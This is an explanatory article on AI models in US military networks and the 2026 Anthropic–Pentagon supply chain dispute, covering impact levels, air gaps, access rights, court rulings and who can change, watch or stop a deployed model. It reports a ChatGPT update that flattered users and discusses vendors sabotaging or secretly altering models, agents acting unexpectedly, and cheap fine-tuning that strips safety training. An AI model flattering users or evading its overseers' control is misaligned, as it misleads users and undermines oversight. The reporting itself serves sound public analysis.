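# AI systems in military software development and command operations

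## Military networks, AI models and access rights

Since 2024 the US Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, has brought commercial artificial intelligence into its daily work. The department, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, gives its workforce a chat platform, GenAI.mil, with models from several American companies. Its targeting and command system, Maven Smart System, uses similar models to help analysts query battlefield data, and military programmers use them to write and translate code. All of these tools rely on large language models, programs trained on enormous collections of writing and computer code to take in text and produce more text. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and one supplier, Anthropic, over how the military may use its model Claude went to court. The case drew public attention to what a supplier, or someone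 who had broken into the supplier, could do to the armed forces through a model, a question that engineers had mostly discussed among themselves. The answer depends largely on details of each tool, such as which network it runs on and what the software around the model permits.

### Networks and impact levels

The US military separates its computer networks by the sensitivity of the information they carry. The trade magazine Electronic Design defines the main ones. NIPRNet carries unclassified information, including material whose distribution the government restricts, and its users can reach the public internet. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret and has its own web pages and email. JWICS carries Top Secret material, along with intelligence that only people with a special clearance may see. An officer who needs all three may have several computers under one desk and a switch that connects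 the screen to one at a time.

Much military computing now runs in commercial clouds, which are data centers that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft operate and rent out. The Pentagon gives each cloud service an impact level (IL) that determines which data it may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, explains the levels in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Each level is based on the type of information and the harm that would follow if someone leaked it, altered it or made it unavailable. There are no levels 1 or 3.

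| Level | Information | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information that needs no special control | The cloud company's ordinary internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records | A military access point that allows close monitoring |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | The same kind of access point |
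| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Government-only clouds that stand alone or connect to Secret networks |

DISA's guide covers classification levels only up to Secret, and missions above that follow other rules. Announcements about AI often use the label IL7, which *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) calls "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. GenAI.mil works at IL5, and Maven runs on classified networks.

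An impact level measures how sensitive the data is, not what a program on that network can do. Of two tools with the same rating, one may only be able to display a document while the other can also rewrite it.

### What an air gap stops

People often call the classified networks air-gapped. The glossary that the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015) prescribes for US agencies defines this to mean that two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. Data still has to cross the gap, because software on a Secret network needs updates, planners there need logistics figures from unclassified systems, and AI models must be brought in.

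*The classified frontier* (2026), from the newsletter Exponential View, describes one such delivery. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed security officers and locked metal briefcases holding a copy of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, but military networks with no download link pose the same physical delivery problem.

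Carrying things by hand is slow, and the Pentagon has been replacing it with cross-domain solutions, which are controlled interfaces between networks of different classification. *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), describes how the transfer type works: filters inspect data on its way across, check it against the rules on what may be released, and reduce the risk of an attack hidden in the content. The NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, part of the National Security Agency, sets the security requirements for these systems and oversees their testing. One of them now serves military programmers. As Mohseni (2025) writes in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, staff used to burn CDs to move data between unclassified and classified systems, and an Amazon-built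 interface now links the IL5 and IL6 sides of DISA's software factory. (A software factory is a shared, largely automated line for building, testing and releasing software.)

Where such an interface moves files automatically, the two networks no longer have an air gap in the strict CNSS sense, even if people still call it one. Protection then depends largely on the filter, which can check a file's format and label and look for known malicious patterns. These checks reveal much less about an approved program that does something else besides its job, or an AI model made of billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line.

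In 2008 malicious software got into classified military networks. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn traced the breach to someone in the Middle East who had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to CHDS, a homeland security center at the Naval Postgraduate School. Lynn said that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* gives a less alarming account. The program belonged to a family that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk, and an intruder would have struggled to get data out because SIPRNet and JWICS have only minimal connections to the public internet.

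Both accounts can be right. An air gap is a strong defense against theft, because stolen data needs a way out, but a weaker one against sabotage, because code or a model already inside the network can corrupt a file or give a bad answer without an outside connection.

### How a model becomes a tool

The core of a language model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. They are files that a person can copy, alter or carry on a portable drive. The weights do nothing while stored on a disk, but anyone who has them can run the model.

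AI models run on computers with specialized chips, and the most capable ones, called frontier models, need a great deal of hardware. Venado, which Los Alamos ranked in 2025 as the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world, runs o3 on NVIDIA processors that several nuclear weapons laboratories share. In a vendor-hosted arrangement, users send requests to computers that the vendor or its cloud partner runs. When the government holds the model's weights, a copy runs on computers the government controls. Responsibility for security also depends on the arrangement. Under DISA's guide, a company that rents out bare computing infrastructure secures the hardware, and the military customer secures nearly everything that runs on it. A company that sells a finished application secures the hardware and software, and the customer is responsible for its data, user accounts and the settings it controls.

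Requests usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get text back. When a supply officer asks which spare parts are running short, for example, ordinary software adds standing instructions (such as to answer only from the attached records), finds the relevant inventory files, and sends the question, instructions and files through the API. The model generates its reply a fragment of a word at a time. The software may then check the reply before logging and displaying it.

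This surrounding layer can make a model hard to replace even when the model itself is easy to swap. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets it exclude a supplier on security grounds, it allowed six months to remove Claude from its classified networks, although one person told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models". *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, as saying that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on", so he could not just turn on a few other models. On September 10, 2026, he said the move off Claude was about 90 percent complete, with the Maven work finished months earlier, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI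 workloads off Anthropic by October*.

An agent is a model that uses tools and takes several steps by itself to finish a task. It can have the same weights as a chatbot, but the software around it treats some of its output as commands. If the model outputs a request to open a file, the software opens the file and returns the contents to the model as text. The model then outputs another request, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something halts it. Because the model produces only text, its ability to act comes from the software and from the accounts and passwords that people have given that software.

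### The five access rights

Security engineers have long described power over a system as a set of permissions. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) defines an "access type" as a privilege to perform an action on an object, such as read, write or execute. An AI integration needs a slightly longer list because someone can also act on the model.

- Read data. An assistant that summarizes maintenance logs has to be able to open the logs.
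- Write data. A scheduling assistant that moves a flight to Thursday alters the squadron's calendar.
- Run actions. A coding tool that installs a program on a server has set something going that continues after the conversation ends.
- Change the model. An administrator loads a new version overnight, and the next morning the same question gets a different answer.
- Stop the model. A vendor closes an account, or a unit takes the server offline.

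Access rights cover both what a tool may do to its surroundings (read, write and run) and what a person or company may do to the tool (change and stop it). The Anthropic case centers on the second kind. In April 2026, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it on classified networks, arguing against the finding that the company is a supply chain risk. Axios (2026) reported the company's position on the right to stop the model in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. Different parties may hold different rights. A unit may be able to switch off a model it cannot retrain, and a vendor may update a model every week without seeing any of the requests soldiers send it.

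### The same model in a chat window and in an agent

In a chat window, the model typically only has the right to read what the user gives it. If a supply officer uploads a parts table with a mistake in it, the model can point out the mistake, and the officer decides whether to correct the table. An agent with the right permissions can open the table itself, change the entry and send the depot a new order. If the model is wrong, the chat user has a chance to notice before anything happens, but an agent's error may go unnoticed until someone unpacks the wrong parts.

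Longer tasks also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the steps are independent, it has about a 60 percent chance (0.99^50) of completing 50 steps without an error. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, which improves the odds, but later steps build on any mistake they miss.

How far the Pentagon has moved from chat to agents is less clear than its figures suggest. In May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (War Department) reported more than 1.3 million GenAI.mil users and "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months. Yet a US official told Vincent in September that the platform offered no API access, could not work inside an inbox and did not let the official build agents. The official also reported doing in 20 minutes, with a private Claude subscription at home, what took four hours on government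 systems. Vincent's article also includes a July Navy photograph of a task force training sailors to build agents. Most likely, the Pentagon counts custom assistants that stay inside the platform, while the official meant software that can reach into other systems. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists chat, files, projects and customized versions of ChatGPT among the features, which fits that explanation. But the Pentagon's announcement did not define "agent", and the number of agents alone is little evidence of their access rights.

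A chat model with no write access can still do harm, because it can shape a great many documents if people copy its answers into them. Another official told Vincent that team members may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. Maven is an intermediate case. According to CSIS, it combines language-model assistants with live intelligence data in a system where a user can also order a strike, so the user can read the model's text and act on it in the same place.

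### Single points of compromise

A single point of compromise is a component whose takeover or failure affects everything that depends on it. Its seriousness depends on three things: how much relies on the component, what the component is permitted to do, and how long a fault goes unnoticed. These can be thought of as multiplying, so a low value for any one limits the damage. A translation tool used by a million people does limited damage if every error is obvious at once, as does an agent with sweeping permissions over only one team's test files. An agent that can alter the code of a hundred teams can do much more. If someone finds its fault within an hour, the repairs take a morning, but if the fault goes unnoticed for six months, nobody can trust the work done in that time.

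The Pentagon talks most about its dependence on individual suppliers. Michael said it had been "single-threaded on one vendor", and he told Vincent that this would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since any supplier's model may fall behind. The eight agreements of May 2026 were meant to fix this. Having more suppliers reduces dependence on any one model, but it does much less to reduce dependence on parts the models share, such as a platform through which all of them reach their users or a transfer system that carries all their updates. An attacker who took over one of these shared parts would reach every model at once.

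How long a fault lasts depends on who is monitoring the system and what kind of fault it is. For cloud services at IL4 and above, DISA expects that the cloud company, the people who run the mission, or the Pentagon's cyber defenders may detect an incident, and it wants them to investigate together. An isolated network can prevent the company from taking part. Everyone notices a crash, but a model that has become slightly worse at one kind of question may go unnoticed for months, because the people who ask seldom have the right answer to compare it with.

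An outsider can break into a component and compromise it. CNSS reserves the term "advanced persistent threat" for the most capable intruders, who have the skill and money to gain a foothold, adapt as defenders respond, and either steal information or wait until they can disrupt something.

A person inside the vendor or the government can also compromise a military system. DISA treats unauthorized access by cloud company staff as a separate danger from hacking, and its main defense against both is to encrypt stored data with keys that only the military controls. At IL4 and above, it also limits administrator jobs to US citizens, nationals and other "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. Insiders can cause harm without being disloyal. By Lynn's account, in 2008 it took only one person with a thumb drive to carry malware onto a classified network.

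The remaining possibility is that the model itself causes harm, without any intruder or insider. It may misread an instruction, invent a fact, or finish a task in a way its operators would have forbidden had they thought of it. In May 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued guidance on AI agents with the NSA and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In a passage that the company newsletter TinyFish reproduces, the agencies tell organizations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Encryption keys and citizenship rules offer little help, because access controls treat a bad edit by an agent with valid credentials as authorized. Tighter access rights help, and they also limit the damage an intruder or insider can do.

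## The contracts between AI companies and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

Claude entered defense work through a partnership that Anthropic formed in November 2024 with Palantir, the data-analysis company that makes Maven Smart System. The partnership brought Claude onto classified networks. In March 2026, with the dispute already in court, the military still used Claude "primarily through Palantir's Maven Smart System", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*.

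Under this arrangement Anthropic supplied Claude to contractors, who supplied it to the military. The contractors accepted a usage policy that limited what the military could do with the model. The main public record of those early terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. By January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

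These limits did not delay Anthropic's approvals. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude was authorized for IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025.

The Pentagon also began dealing directly with the developers. On July 14, 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which buys and runs the Pentagon's shared AI tools, made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each award was capped at $200 million over two years, with no guarantee that the Pentagon would spend that much. CDAO (2025) described the purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows" for many kinds of mission.

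### What each side gets besides software

Parts of the agreements became public in September 2026. For The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reporters obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for the armed forces and to trade information with them.

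The military may give the companies briefings on its operational missions and threats, datasets for testing models on military tasks, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and send engineers and policy staff to tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how U.S. adversaries use AI. These exchanges are partly meant to improve the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

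The exchange increases what a break-in at a vendor could expose. An intruder who found the right files could learn which tasks the military wants AI to do, and how well the models do them, without breaking into a military network.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that such forecasts have so far had little evidence behind them and have favored speculative risks that suit the companies. She wants independent assessments instead. Her objection is reasonable, since a vendor that reports a serious flaw may lose a sale. But the Pentagon has a reason to ask for forecasts, because outsiders seldom get to study a model before its release. The forecasts are probably useful as a first warning but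 a poor substitute for the Pentagon's own tests.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

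Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake might be so grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the military switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

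The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations. Joel Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping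 control over lawful military uses.

A contract limited only by law lets the Pentagon do whatever Congress has not prohibited. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law forbids the Pentagon to use lethal autonomous weapons. The main restraint is a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Pentagon can change itself, and she asked whether Hegseth planned to do so. She also noted that the department buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Defenders of such a contract can reply that the country governs every other weapon through elected officials, not the manufacturer's terms of service. The Pentagon's demand for these terms also doesn't prove that it planned to use AI for lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI, which negotiated with the Pentagon that same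 week, reported that officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

Hegseth ended the February 24 meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

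### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on the day the ultimatum expired. xAI had made a similar deal earlier in the month. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the agreement's wording, which lets the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes". It also lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social scoring.

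The contract language is weaker than that list. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On a plain reading, that forbids only what other rules already forbid. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later, looser policy would not loosen the contract. The company also relies on providing the model only through the cloud, where it runs and can update its own safety filters, and on keeping cleared OpenAI staff involved. A drone that has to operate without a connection could not run a cloud-only model.

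On March 2, OpenAI added a passage ruling out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. The passage addresses part of Warren's concern about commercial data. But it covers only deliberate surveillance, so it doesn't settle what happens to information about Americans that the system collects by accident.

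OpenAI accepted wording that Anthropic had refused, and by its own account kept more technical control than Anthropic had. If OpenAI's filters work as it describes, the company can still block a use that the military considers lawful. The Pentagon accepted this on the same day that Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. It may have treated the two companies differently because OpenAI conceded in writing that lawful purposes are allowed, or because of its relationship with each company. Without the full text of the contract, outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI and the Pentagon would resolve a conflict between a filter and an order.

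The papers that The Intercept obtained include an amendment dated February 27 that provides for OpenAI to place engineers within the military to help staff set up and use its system. Some would work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The section may cover OpenAI's checks on the Pentagon, the Pentagon's checks on OpenAI, or both. The Google and xAI papers have no similar section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have no such terms, because the government had released classified-network papers only for OpenAI. Similar sections may be in documents not yet released.

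### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Developers train their models to decline some requests. The public version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to rank people as targets for drone strikes. A military user may need a model that declines less often, and one of the released papers suggests that the Pentagon asked for one. That paper, update P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 agreement, calls for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates".

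OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause is in force. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the reporters had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the documents they received was marked as a draft. A separate document, which both parties signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation, and days later wrote that the document was not the final version. OpenAI's spokesman said the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in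 any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but it is less clear whether OpenAI ever signed it. The Pentagon's denial covers only active contracts, so it would be true even if an earlier version had contained the words. OpenAI goes further and says it "has never agreed" to them. The correct version of P00003 would show whether it did, and the Justice Department lawyer promised that version without giving a date. The February 27 update has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all its text.

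### Eight more agreements in May 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon announced more agreements for its classified networks, at IL6 and IL7. Warren, citing the Pentagon's announcement, lists eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies differ in what they supply. NVIDIA is best known for its chips, Amazon and Oracle mainly rent out computing, and Reflection had not yet released a model when Warren wrote in July.

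The agreements allow "lawful operational use", and the Pentagon had disclosed little else about them. Warren asked for the full text, whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether any had received an offer that Anthropic had not. She also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to accept the standard it had refused.

### The designation

In a social media post late in the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a defense contractor from using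 Claude to answer customer emails.

The formal designation followed on March 3. It rested mainly on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The risk had grown, in his account, because the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted an approval role in operations, turned to the press while talks continued, and questioned the use of its technology in active operations. At a March hearing, the Washington Examiner reported, government lawyer Eric Hamilton said Anthropic might go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software". By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might sabotage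 a future version before delivering it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in its March injunction that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. The Pentagon used two laws at once. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code dates from a 2010 concern about foreign attacks through the technology supply chain, and section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act can go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in California.

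### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her first ground was free speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his post, Michael had cited its statements to the press in his memorandum, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin disagreed, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk.

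She also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice of its reasons and no chance to answer before acting. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. She read this as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough, but the letters to Congress contained no such discussion. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided the risk assessment that Pentagon rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

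Several facts made the stated reasons look to her like a pretext. Three days before he announced the designation, Hegseth had raised the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The government could answer that a signed contract would have removed the risk it feared. But it told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and signing a contract would not remove that risk.

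The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court had been more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable"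 and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On September 25 Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The case depended on how to read the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that all of these verbs describe hostile acts. The majority held that to manipulate a product can mean to control it skillfully, without a bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side. The relevant issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*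 (2026) reports that the court pointed to the restrictions the company builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The court also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

In the California record, by contrast, that dispute consists of one remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor, after which Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

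Henderson read the same verbs, and the history of the law, as aimed at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a certain manipulator. This is the most serious difficulty with the ruling, because the unpredictability that troubled Katsas and Rao is common to all large language models. In California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Anthropic differed in the terms it insisted on, and OpenAI's control over its own filters could expose it to the same label if relations soured. The majority's best answer is that Congress gave the judgment to the secretary, who bears the consequences if a tool fails in combat. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance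 the competing risks".

### How both rulings can stand

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The Pentagon acted on a refused contract term |
| Notice | None before the government acted | Prompt, with a fair chance to contest |
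| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The two courts reviewed different orders under different laws. Lin struck down the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic, and the agencies' enforcement of the president's directive. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the commerce ban. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713, which Lin's court had no power to review. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors build or run for it. Civilian agencies can still use Claude, and so can defense contractors in their unrelated business.

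The courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed on the Constitution, based on largely the same events. Part of this difference arose because Lin was judging a government-wide ban and a boycott as well as the designation. But she saw punishment for speech, while the majority in Washington saw a disagreement over a contract term, and the two views are hard to reconcile. Neither court has to follow the other, and appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states.

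The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and that court paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the decision conflicts with Lin's (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Samuel Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing would decide only whether the section 4713 exclusion stands.

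## Who can change, watch or stop a deployed model

Where a model's weights are and who runs the machines around them determine who can read the requests, replace the model or shut it down. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether, and how, the company could affect its models "before or after" delivering them to the Pentagon, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, which reprints the court's April 2026 order. Anthropic answered that it loses access to Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, as Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. The same answer would be false for a model that runs on the vendor's own computers.

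One request can serve to compare the arrangements. A maintenance officer gives a model forty inspection reports and asks which helicopters need work first.

### On the vendor's own servers

The officer's software sends the question and the reports through the vendor's API. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the vendor's computers must decrypt it because a model can only work on readable text. The vendor's software may then run the request through classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognize content such as a request for help with a nerve agent. The main model, whose weights are stored in the memory of the vendor's chips, writes the answer. The answer may pass through more classifiers before reaching the officer.

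Here the vendor has nearly every right over the model, and the officer's unit can only cut its own connection. The vendor can read the requests, unless it has committed not to, and can replace the model without changing its name. Some vendors let customers stay on a specific dated version, but the vendor decides how long to keep that version running.

Vendors have changed and withdrawn models after deployment. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it within days. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users because the US government had ordered limits on foreign access, as *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traced the events to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon. The withdrawal shows that a vendor's ability to stop a model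 is also useful to anyone who can give the vendor orders.

### In a government cloud region

A government cloud region is a group of data centers that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft sets apart for public agencies, with screened staff and separate connections. The vendor gives the cloud company a copy of its model. The officer's request goes through a military access point to the region, where the cloud company's service runs the model and returns the answer without using the vendor's servers. Amazon, for example, states in the documentation for Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that it copies each model into accounts it controls. The model's developer has no access to those accounts or to what customers type.

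The cloud company can switch the model off, and its machines handle every request. The Pentagon's main protection against cloud staff is to encrypt stored data with keys that only the military controls. This does not protect an officer's reports while the model is processing them, because they must be decrypted first. Some newer chips can shield their memory even from the people who run the machine, but only if the service uses that feature.

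The vendor still trains each new version, and the cloud company decides when to offer it and when to retire the old one. An intruder at the vendor would see no requests and could interfere only by tampering with the next version. An intruder at the cloud company could do much more, because that company's machines hold the model, the requests and often the officer's stored files.

### A sealed copy on a classified network

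If the inspection reports are Secret, the officer types the question into an application on SIPRNet. The application sends it to a server on the same network, which runs a copy of the model that someone has carried across the air gap or sent through a cross-domain solution. The vendor has no connection to this copy, so it cannot read the logs, replace the model or shut it down.

Whoever runs the server can change, watch or stop a deployed model, and that is often a contractor. Cloud companies operate classified regions for the government, and Palantir supplies Maven. The company that made the model cannot access the deployed copy, but administrators at the company hosting it can.

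To update a sealed copy of a model, the recipients test a newly delivered file, and an administrator then loads it in place of the old one. Until then, the old model keeps the same knowledge and faults.

### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. OpenAI did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, under a license that lets people run, alter and redistribute it. NVIDIA, one of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements, publishes the weights of its Nemotron models. A military unit could download these weights to an unclassified computer, check them, and move them to its own server. The officer's request would then take the same route as with a sealed copy, but the developer might not know that the unit was using its model.

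The unit can also change the model, for example by training it further on old maintenance records so that it learns the squadron's abbreviations. It can train away the model's refusals too, with little effort. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own service for customizing models. The company could later screen the examples that customers submit there, but nobody screens the examples that a unit uses on its own server.

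The unit gives up any help from the developer. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Someone in the unit has to notice the correction and install it.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see requests | Who ships updates | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own servers | The vendor | The vendor and the customer | The vendor, when it chooses | The vendor; the customer can only disconnect |
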